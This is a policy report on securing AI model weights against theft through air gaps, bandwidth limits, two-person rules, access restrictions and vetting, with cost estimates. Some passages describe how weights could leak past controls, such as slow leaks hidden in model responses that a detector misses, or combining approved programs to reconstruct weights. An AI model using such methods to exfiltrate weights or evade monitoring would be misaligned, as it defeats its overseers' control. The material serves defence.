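Nobody yet knows which percentage is realistic. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access to the weights. At SL3 and above, RAND's rules permit that access only on an isolated computer or network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities and similar measures to reshape how organisations work, but they give no figure. They also think that protecting a company's techniques conflicts more with productivity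 than protecting its weights does, because staff carry the techniques in their heads and discuss them all day.

The loss may be smaller for the kind of company the SL5 Standard is meant for. If models do most of the research inside the network, fewer people have to work under its restrictions. But those models would lose direct access to the web and to public software, which human researchers rely on constantly.

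Only some of these numbers rest on measurement. Epoch AI used recorded electricity prices, reported land areas and published construction costs, but its total comes from a model, not a real site. The "tens of billions" is a guess, and so is any percentage for lost productivity. Nevo recommends starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones. A developer could use such a pilot to measure how much slower people work behind an air gap, at a small fraction of the cost of a full site.

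### A cheaper rival: limiting outbound bandwidth

A developer could leave its systems connected and restrict how fast data flows out of them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that AI models produce, gives the basic argument for this. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. This holds only if the limit covers every exit, including disks that people carry out.

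The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. RAND advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief might compress them or need only part of them. The table therefore gives two theft times for a one-terabyte file.

| Limit on data leaving | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second, as in the first section's example | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
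| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (RAND, SL3, for researchers who run their own code on the weights) | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND also gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 111 bytes per second. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 285 years to release.

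For a file of this size, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit. The two limits are equal only for a 12-terabyte model. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper. An SL5 system must also meet the SL4 rules, so the tighter SL4 limit would still apply to network connections. RAND says the SL4 threshold needs more research, and Thiergart and colleagues have not set one.

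Limits this tight suit a model that only a few researchers use, but a commercial service has to send out far more data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a service sends its customers a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about four bytes each. It needs an outbound link of 4 megabytes per second, and a thief who took over the whole link could copy one terabyte in less than three days. Compression would help the defender, because text generally shrinks more than weights do. If the service could compress its answers to a tenth of their size, it could lower the limit to 0.4 megabytes per second, and the theft would take about 29 days.

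*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very tight limit, where it would only answer short questions from a weaker model that writes the full replies to customers. This would give some of the protection of isolation to a model that is on sale, which can't be air-gapped.

The limit cannot be zero while the model has customers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a check on whether a server's responses are ones the model would normally produce, which makes it harder for a thief to hide stolen data in them. The method caught some leaks quickly but did not detect the slowest within 250 responses. Stealing a whole model through leaks that slow might be impractical, but a thief could still use them to steal a small secret.

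Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until copying the weights undetected became very difficult. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data moved out of its systems. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, even though compression weakens them.

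RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output bandwidth. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a limit that researchers never notice on an internal model could severely disrupt a public service. A bandwidth limit should cost far less than an air gap, because it needs no new building and lets the developer keep its customers.

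Limiting outgoing data also protects less than an air gap, because it does nothing to stop malicious software from coming in and sabotaging a model. It also doesn't protect a valuable idea that fits in a few sentences, although an air gap does little about that either if an employee can repeat the idea to an outsider.

A developer that already has a good bandwidth limit gets less from adding an air gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of theft over the network is 1%, that a bandwidth limit would cut it to 0.3%, and that an air gap would cut it to 0.1% with or without the limit. The air gap removes 0.9 percentage points of risk by itself but only 0.2 when added to the limit, and it costs nearly the same in both cases.

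## Two-person rules, from nuclear weapons to intelligence agencies and AI laboratories

A two-person rule directly addresses theft by employees who work inside an air gap, which the air gap itself does little to prevent. The thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and how hard that is depends on what the second person has to do.

### Presence, approval and split secrets

The simplest two-person rule requires two people to be in the room, each watching the other. It suits physical acts, such as pulling a disk out of a server, as long as each understands what the other is doing.

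Under an approval rule, the system blocks an employee's work until somebody else approves it. The approver can be in another city and usually sees only the request, not what the employee does afterward. An employee who gets permission to move the weights to a test machine might then copy them from there.

Splitting a decryption key between two custodians prevents either from decrypting the stored weights alone, even if nobody is watching. Suppose the key were the single digit 7. One custodian receives a random digit, say 4, and the other receives 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If a sum passes 9, they keep only its last digit.) The custodian with the 4 learns nothing about the key, since the missing digit could be anything from 0 to 9 and each would give a different key. Real keys are far longer, but the same method works on every digit. The protection ends when the custodians combine their shares,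 because whoever controls the machine that loads the decrypted weights can copy them.

Equipment can also force two people to act together. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II nuclear missile, which launched only if two keys were turned at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

### Custody of US nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended May 2021) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand, so a guard who can't tell a repair from sabotage doesn't count as the second person. For model weights, the equivalent would be an approver who can read the code in a request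 and see what it would do to the file.

The same manual tells units to use as few people as the operation allows, so the two-person rule does not reflect a general preference for more staff. The manual also allows units to depart from most safety rules in an emergency.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), which the service has since folded into a broader instruction, required staff to report a violation whenever a lone person in a "no-lone zone" had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. Nobody had to prove that the person touched anything. An AI developer could likewise treat it as a breach if any single account can export the weights, whether or not anyone has used that ability.

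A newer policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), still relies on the manual for its procedures. It also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers secrets about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards. By the same reasoning, the engineers who maintain a laboratory's approval software should not serve as approvers.

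### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators had the same kind of access. Most were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013).

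Alexander announced a two-person rule, but descriptions of it varied over the next month. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that the agency was considering requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) described a second check on each attempt to access such data. By July the rule required two administrators to work simultaneously, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). An account quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* said that server rooms were now locked and only teams of two could enter. Alexander warned that the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix.

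A locked server room doesn't stop an administrator who logs in from a desk, but a check on each attempt to open a file would apply both to that administrator and to someone inside the room.

Three years later, auditors visited four sites to assess seven of the 40 reforms that the NSA began after the leak. They found that the agency had carried out two effectively and two partially, and had not effectively carried out the other three (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, 2016).

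The NSA had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. It had no guidance on managing the keys, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found server racks unlocked at three of the four sites, so anyone who got into those rooms could reach the equipment. The NSA had also failed to reduce the number of users with special privileges. It no longer had the spreadsheet with its original count, and the number rose steadily after it made some users reapply.

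The NSA replied that no single measure could remove the threat and that its layers of defence had cut the risk significantly. It conceded that it had reacted in a hurry instead of planning. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but did not change its findings.

The audit is good evidence that the rule is hard to carry out. The NSA still left racks unlocked despite a recent disaster, an order from its director and a deadline of June 2015. The audit is weaker evidence about whether the rule works, because the reform it examined concerned entry to rooms. The broader promise, a second check on every attempt to reach sensitive data, was not among the seven. A regulator of AI developers should therefore ask which kind of rule a company has adopted, and then test on site whether the company follows it.

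### Minot: four checks that failed together

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Everyone involved believed the missiles carried no warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. Staff had replaced one of the two racks of missiles due to fly, but their daily work document still listed the old rack, whose warheads had not been removed.

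Four groups should have caught this but didn't: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer from the aircrew inspected only one rack, the harmless one. After landing, the missiles sat on the tarmac for nine hours until a Barksdale crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

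The checks had decayed over years in several ways, all of which inspectors had missed. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before anyone did anything else in the store, but crews had begun hooking up the tow vehicle during it to save time. A sheet of paper had replaced the cones and placards around the harmless missiles. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record, with serial numbers, each time bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next. When the Defense Science Board interviewed crews afterwards, some did not think that "verify" meant physically looking.

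If each check overlooked a live warhead one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all four would fail only once in 10,000 times. The failures at Minot were not independent, because the crews shared the same false belief and each had reason to assume that the previous crew had looked. The crew that found the warheads worked at another base and had played no part in the mistake.

One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and the checks in this one missed a mistake rather than a theft. A thief would be more likely to get past them, because a thief can choose when to try. An employee who knows that colleagues approve requests late on Fridays without reading them will submit a request then.

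Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that three and a half years after the incident, the board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units.

### When more people mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* responded to calls for more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It describes three ways extra guards can reduce security. A common-mode error is a single failure that defeats several safeguards at once, such as when a new guard turns out to be the thief. Social shirking means each person makes less effort because others are on duty. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the site seems safer.

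Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated these ideas at a simple site with a growing guard force. Common-mode errors could make the extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not have that effect. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is internally consistent, but not how often extra guards are counterproductive at real sites.

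Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts the danger and adds others, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cites interviews suggesting that some American nuclear plants had such problems. But he points out that these arguments prove only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. I think this is also the right reading of Sagan, and the benefit is easy to see with a two-person rule.

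People who guard against theft may also steal. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. It also warns of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that well-liked employees are trustworthy.

A presence rule can add to this danger by bringing more people into the room. Suppose 20 technicians each enter a server hall alone, and a new rule gives each one a partner who would otherwise have no access. There are now 40 potential thieves instead of 20. If all are equally likely to be corrupt, the rule reduces theft only if partners stop more than half of the attempts. Attentive partners should easily stop that many, but bored ones might not. An approval rule adds less risk, because the approver never needs access to the weights.

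### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose, with an invented figure, that each employee has a 1% chance of being corrupt. Someone who can copy the weights alone is then a thief with probability 1 in 100. If the theft needs two corrupt people, and one person's corruption says nothing about the other's, the chance is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Two things can spoil this result. A corrupt employee may recruit an honest partner with money, friendship or a shared grievance, and even an honest partner may fail to notice the theft. Let p be the chance that any one person is corrupt, r the chance that a corrupt person wins over an otherwise honest partner, and m the chance that a partner who stays honest misses the theft. The chance that the partner is corrupt or becomes so is

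q = p + r(1 − p),

and the chance of a successful theft is

p × [q + (1 − q) × m].

The formula also covers two people who were corrupt from the start for a common reason, for example because a foreign agency planted both. In that case, r is the statistical correlation between them.

| Chance of winning over a partner (r) | Chance that an honest partner misses the theft (m) | Chance of theft by a given pair |
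|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 in 920 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 in 200 |
| 0 | 20% | 1 in 480 |
| 10% | 20% | 1 in 350 |

For simplicity, these figures assume that only one member of the pair starts the theft. Most of the theoretical benefit disappears if there is even a modest chance that this person recruits the other, or if the approver misses one theft in five. In every row, the chance of theft is still lower than the 1 in 100 for one person acting alone.

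Laboratory evidence suggests that recruitment is a real concern. In 2011, the economist Jan Schikora tested the "four eyes" principle, which holds that two people should share a sensitive decision, and found that requiring joint decisions in a bribery game increased corruption. The partners could exchange messages, and their discussions tended to end in favor of profit. Players in a laboratory risk far less than an employee who steals weights, so the result is a poor guide to how often staff would collude, but it suggests that the two people should not be able to bargain privately over a request.

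How a developer forms the pairs matters as well. Suppose that 50 employees can reach the weights, each independently corrupt with probability 1%:

- If each can act alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 39%.
- If the developer divides them into 25 permanent pairs, the chance that some pair is entirely corrupt is 0.25%.
- If any two can act together, the chance that the staff includes two corrupt people is 9%.

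People who work in permanent pairs for years have time to become friends and accomplices. The American government's security catalogue suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. But rotation will eventually pair two spies who already know each other. A reasonable compromise is for software to choose the approver at random for each request, and to flag employees who keep withdrawing requests until a particular colleague is chosen.

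Hackers complicate the calculation further because they don't need corrupt employees. An intruder who controls two people's laptops can make a request on one and approve it on the other. If both laptops run the same flawed software, breaking into the second may take little extra work. A presence rule makes this harder, as does an approval device separate from the laptop.

### The rule for model weights

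The SL5 Standard uses all three forms. For approvals, Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide which commands need two people, but emphasise operations involving the most dangerous models or the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must be a custodian with the draft's highest clearance. Developers can enforce the rule with split secrets or with software that waits for several approvals. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because private companies cannot vet staff well enough to rule out sophisticated spies.

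The presence rule requires two authorised people to be in the protected rooms at all times. Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including employees with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort, and the developer must log what they do.

This rule applies well beyond the server hall. The draft places every access point to the isolated network inside protected rooms, including those in remote offices, so the rule also covers researchers working at terminals. A developer would have to give most of its researchers the highest clearance or pay for many escorts. Clearing most researchers would undermine the purpose of a clearance designed for the few people who look after the weights. A later draft could avoid the problem by limiting the strictest presence rule to the rooms that hold the weights.

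Current practice is more modest. The rule Anthropic announced in 2025 requires only approval. As with the NSA, the announcement does not show how consistently staff follow the rule. CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, a summary of Bunn and Sagan's lessons, advises, "Don't assume that security rules are followed."

Two-person rules need an exception for emergencies. According to the government catalogue that the draft builds on, waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety demands an immediate response. If an intruder is copying the weights, one employee should be able to cut the connection alone, and two people should have to agree before it is restored.

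### Staff time and delay

The cost depends mostly on how often the rule applies. The estimates below use invented workloads and assume 250 working days a year and £150 for an hour of anyone's time. For example, ten rare operations a day make 2,500 a year, which cost about £94,000 at 0.25 hours each.

| Rule | Assumed workload | Second person's time, per year | Waiting time, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
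| Approval for rare operations, such as copying or moving weights | 10 a day; 15 minutes to check, one hour's wait | £94,000 | £375,000 |
| Approval for daily work | 200 researchers with 5 requests a day each; 5 minutes to check, 15 minutes' wait | £3.1 million | £9.4 million |
| An extra person in one room, day and night | 8,760 hours | £1.3 million | None |
| Escorts for researchers | 200 researchers, 8 hours a day, one escort for every ten | £6 million | None |

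The waiting figures are upper limits because they count all waiting time as lost work. Under HSE's rules, a developer could count only the output it actually loses, and a researcher can often switch to another task for an hour.

Idle chips can't switch to other work so easily. On Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $1 million (about £750,000) an hour. If a large training run stops at three in the morning and restarting it needs a second approval, an hour's wait could cost more than a year of checking rare operations. Keeping an approver on duty day and night would cost about £1.3 million a year at the same hourly staff rate, so it would pay for itself by preventing two such delays.

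Approval for daily work costs about 27 times as much as approval for rare operations, and probably adds less security per request, because people who check hundreds of requests stop reading them. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to its full weights, so a developer can let researchers work through interfaces that make copying difficult. A second person is then needed only when someone wants to bypass those interfaces, for example to export a file or change who has access.

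HSE expects duty holders to consider risks location by location, so a developer could not use the cost of the expensive rule to justify refusing the cheap one. The distinction will matter more as models do more of the research. Automated researchers could submit requests day and night, far faster than people could check them. Two copies of the same model would be poor substitutes for two people because the same trick might fool both.

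## Restricting which researchers can reach the weights

The fewer people who can reach the weights, the fewer actions a two-person rule has to cover. A developer can restrict access in four ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

1. It can shorten the list of people whose accounts can open the file.
2. It can make those people work through an interface, meaning software that runs the model and returns its outputs but not its weights.
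3. It can allow only approved programs on the machines that hold the weights, so that nobody can write and run new code there.
4. It can divide its projects into compartments and admit each employee only to some of them, which hides ideas and results as well as weights.

The experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND points out that a good interface makes this disagreement less important, since an employee who can only query a model is much less dangerous than one who can copy it. RAND's benchmark for SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, includes both a shorter access list and an interface.

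### Which work needs the weights

Thiergart and colleagues identify four activities whose computer systems need direct access to the weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and interpretability research. The people doing this work often need less access than their systems do. The table's last column describes typical work, and there will be exceptions.

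| Work | Does a program have to read the weights? | Does the researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Rarely. The researcher sets up the run and watches measurements of its progress. |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Rarely. The researcher supplies examples and settings. |
| Interpretability | Yes | Often. New methods may need any part of the model's internals. |
| Testing a model by questioning it | Yes, to produce the answers | No |
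| Collecting data, designing products, experiments on small models | No | No |

Restricting access is especially hard for interpretability research because researchers don't know in advance which of the model's internal values will matter. They look at some of them, have an idea and look again a minute later.

The SL5 Standard bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave, where every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. A researcher who wants one more measurement therefore has to write a program and wait for it to be approved. Elsewhere in the isolated network, researchers and AI models may run code that has not been through full human review, but that code cannot access the weights directly.

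Approving programs one at a time doesn't stop a thief from combining several harmless operations into a harmful one. For example, a program that reports the sum of the first 100 weights reveals little, as does one that reports the sum of the first 99, but subtracting the second sum from the first gives the 100th weight. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such combinations, so an enclave still needs its limit on outgoing data.

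### The five sensitivity tiers

The draft assigns each job a tier based on how much access the job gives to the most dangerous models and to the systems that protect them, and obligations increase with the tier.

| Tier | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
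| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees, and notice of travel |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | Special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone, including staff in the lowest tier, fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Those intervals are close for jobs with such different access, and checking ordinary staff so often makes the draft expensive. A developer could probably check its lowest tier much less often without adding much risk to the weights.

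Thiergart and colleagues think private vetting may not be enough without government help, and they have not yet worked out how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard.

### Why the number of people matters

Suppose that each person with access has a small chance, p, of causing a theft in a given year, because somebody recruits, deceives or hacks them. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft among n people is

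1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When n × p is small, this is nearly equal to n × p, so the risk rises almost in proportion to the number of people. The values of p below are invented.

| Chance per person per year | With 1,000 people | With 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | 39% |

In the first two rows, cutting the list by 95% cuts the risk by about 95%. In the last row it cuts the risk by only about 60%, because 50 people are already enough to make a theft fairly likely.

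The first row can also be used to value the removal of each person from the access list. In the middle case of the earlier harm estimate, a theft has a 30% chance of causing £9.1 billion of harm. Removing one person therefore averts 0.00001 × 0.3 × £9.1 billion, or about £27,000 of expected harm a year, and cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 averts about £26 million a year. The model gives the same £27,000 for an interpretability researcher who uses the weights every day and a former team member whose account is still open. A developer should therefore start by closing unused accounts, which costs almost nothing.

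### When the attacker chooses the person

This model assumes that employees are compromised at random, but an intelligence agency picks its target. Suppose that 2% of staff would give up the weights for enough money or under enough pressure, and that the agency can work out who they are. It will almost certainly find at least one among 1,000 employees, and it still has a 64% chance among 50. Cutting the access list by 95% therefore reduces the risk by only about a third.

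A shorter list also lets the agency concentrate its effort. The $10 million that RAND allots to an SL4-class operation comes to $10,000 for each of 1,000 people, or $200,000 for each of 50. But the developer could also interview and closely monitor 50 people at a reasonable cost, which it could not do for 1,000.

The assumption of independence does not hold for hacking. If every laptop in the company runs the same flawed program, an intruder who can break into one can probably break into any of them, so it hardly matters whether 50 or 1,000 of their owners have access.

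The official list may also be too short, because software can have access that its users were never meant to have. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he had also used an AI tool for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. The case did not involve weights, but an AI assistant that can read everything in a company effectively gives the same access to everyone who can query it. A developer counting who can reach the weights should include its AI agents and their users.

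### What restrictions have cost research

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, with stricter controls on information and enhanced vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees could reach only the projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, in a Financial Times quote repeated in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI later refined the policy.

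These accounts all come from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and none measures how much the work slowed. Later reporting suggests that the compartments had gaps. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described a shared code store where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Banning staff from discussing a project in the corridor achieves little if the whole company can read its code. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

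AsiaOne also reports, citing one source, that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. That work covered much more than access to weights, so it is weak evidence of the burden a shorter access list would impose. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. His remark is good evidence of the pressure on companies, but not of how much security would slow them down.

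The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is another historical example, though it adds little measurement. It tried to tell each worker only what the job required. In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Secrecy cannot explain the whole difference, because Feynman had just taken over the group and it also found ways to run several problems at once.

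Openness also carried a security risk. Scientists at Los Alamos shared more with each other than those at the project's other sites did, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, who had passed security vetting, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartments might have limited what he learned, but he needed much of that information for his work on the bomb's design.

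The economist Daniel Gross studied this effect more systematically in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), using about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. Secrecy seems to have kept the technology out of public view, but it also held back later inventions that would have built on it. Gross studied secrecy between organisations, so the result applies to compartments inside one company only by analogy.

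All of this evidence is about hiding ideas, but limiting who can open a file hides very few of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central principle for protecting a developer's techniques, and think a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its techniques. A law on the theft of weights would therefore support the first three restrictions much better than the fourth.

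A rough estimate shows where the cost of those three would fall. At the £150 an hour used for two-person rules, a researcher's working year costs £300,000. In this example, which uses invented percentages, a developer cuts its list from 1,000 people to 50. If the 950 people who now use an interface lose 1% of their time, that costs £2.85 million a year. If the remaining 50 may run only approved code and lose 20% of their time, that costs another £3 million, so the strictest rule costs about as much as the interface does, though it affects far fewer people. These figures leave out any delay to new models, which could cost far more.

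### When safety researchers lose access

Some of the researchers who most need the weights work on safety. Interpretability researchers look for signs that a model is deceiving its users or hiding an ability, and a ban on interactive coding would slow them more than almost anyone. If a developer shortens its access list by removing teams that earn no money, it may remove safety researchers first.

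Outside testers face the same problem. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that independent evaluators will need more access to help developers find security flaws as models become more sophisticated. The EU's Code of Practice provides for "appropriate access" for these evaluators but does not define it.

Safety researchers can avoid part of the burden of a restriction by developing their methods on open-weight models, which are only months behind, and then submitting a finished program for approval to run on the protected model. This does not help with a danger that appears only in the most capable model. HSE counts a reduction in other risks as a benefit of a measure, so a consistent regulator would subtract any risk that a restriction adds. Otherwise, a developer could meet a duty to prevent theft by making its own model harder to check.

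### Vetting by nationality or background

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. The order restricted using the models rather than copying their weights, but it shows how much disruption a rule based on nationality can cause.

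A ban on foreign nationals would exclude many of the people who build these models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them may now be American citizens, so the ban would affect a smaller share. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. The order lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to test his prediction.

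Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will steal. Snowden was an American, and a foreign agency that cannot use its own citizens will recruit someone else's. Nationality can matter in individual cases, such as when a government can threaten an employee's family at home, but asking about that threat directly is more informative than asking about citizenship.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers that they generally may not restrict hiring by national origin, and that they may restrict it by citizenship or immigration status only if a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires them to. Export controls do not by themselves justify reserving a job for citizens. However, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States counts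 as exporting it to that person's country, so the employer may need a licence first.

Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, and matching the depth of the checks to the access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of official watch lists. Those who use unreleased models would answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts abroad, and the few who can move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. These tiers are close to the SL5 Standard's, but the checks at the lowest tier are much lighter. Some exclusions would remain for Chinese citizens, for example, who might have to stay out of tests designed to draw weapons-related information from a model, which would leave fewer people to do safety research.

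In California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an investigative background report from another company must tell the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy. These rules protect candidates from false accusations, but they could also let a suspected spy read what investigators had found.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality and national origins in its definition of race, so an employer that refused access on those grounds would usually be discriminating unlawfully. As an exception, section 192 allows proportionate action to safeguard national security. A developer that relied on this exception would have to explain why checks on individuals were not enough.

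The gross disproportion test would do little to protect researchers, because the developer could count the work it lost by excluding a researcher but not the damage to that researcher's career.

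## The test applied to all three controls

The gross disproportion test can give opposite answers about the same air gap, depending on which other controls the developer counts first. The example in this section shows how, and all its numbers are invented to show the reasoning. A developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and a theft would do $20 billion of harm to other people, so the expected harm is $2 billion a year. Three controls are available:

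- Restricted access costs $300 million a year and removes 20% of the remaining risk.
- A two-person rule costs $500 million a year and removes 15%.
- An air gap costs $8 billion a year and removes 50%.

"Remaining" means the risk left when the developer adds the control. The costs are net of savings. The air gap's cost is high for a single site, because it is close to Epoch AI's estimate for running a one-gigawatt data centre. That figure would better fit a company that isolates several sites and loses a lot of research output as a result.

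### From the cheapest control upwards

| Control, in the order taken | Cost per year | Chance of theft, before and after | Harm averted per year | Cost ÷ harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | $0.3 billion | 10% to 8% | $0.40 billion | 0.75 |
| Two-person rule | $0.5 billion | 8% to 6.8% | $0.24 billion | 2.1 |
| Air gap | $8 billion | 6.8% to 3.4% | $0.68 billion | 11.8 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require only restricted access. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must also adopt the two-person rule, but it may refuse the air gap because that control's cost-to-benefit ratio of 11.8 is just above 10.

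Ireland's energy regulator, CER, describes this kind of ordering in its *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013), which it wrote for oil and gas companies. A company can rank measures by how much risk each removes per unit of cost. CER points out that the ranking does not show where to stop, so the company still needs a disproportion factor. CER wants a robust justification for any factor below 10.

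### A margin too narrow to rely on

The air gap's ratio exceeds the factor by only 18%. Under HSE's sensitivity rule, if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, the developer would have a compelling case only at a ratio above 30. This air gap would have to cost more than $20.4 billion a year to reach that. Any one of these changes would bring the ratio down to 10:

- a theft does $23.5 billion of harm instead of $20 billion
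- the chance of theft is 11.8% a year instead of 10%
- the air gap removes 59% of the remaining risk instead of 50%
- the air gap costs $6.8 billion a year instead of $8 billion.

Nobody can estimate the harm from a theft to within 18%, so a regulator would have good reason to reject the developer's case.

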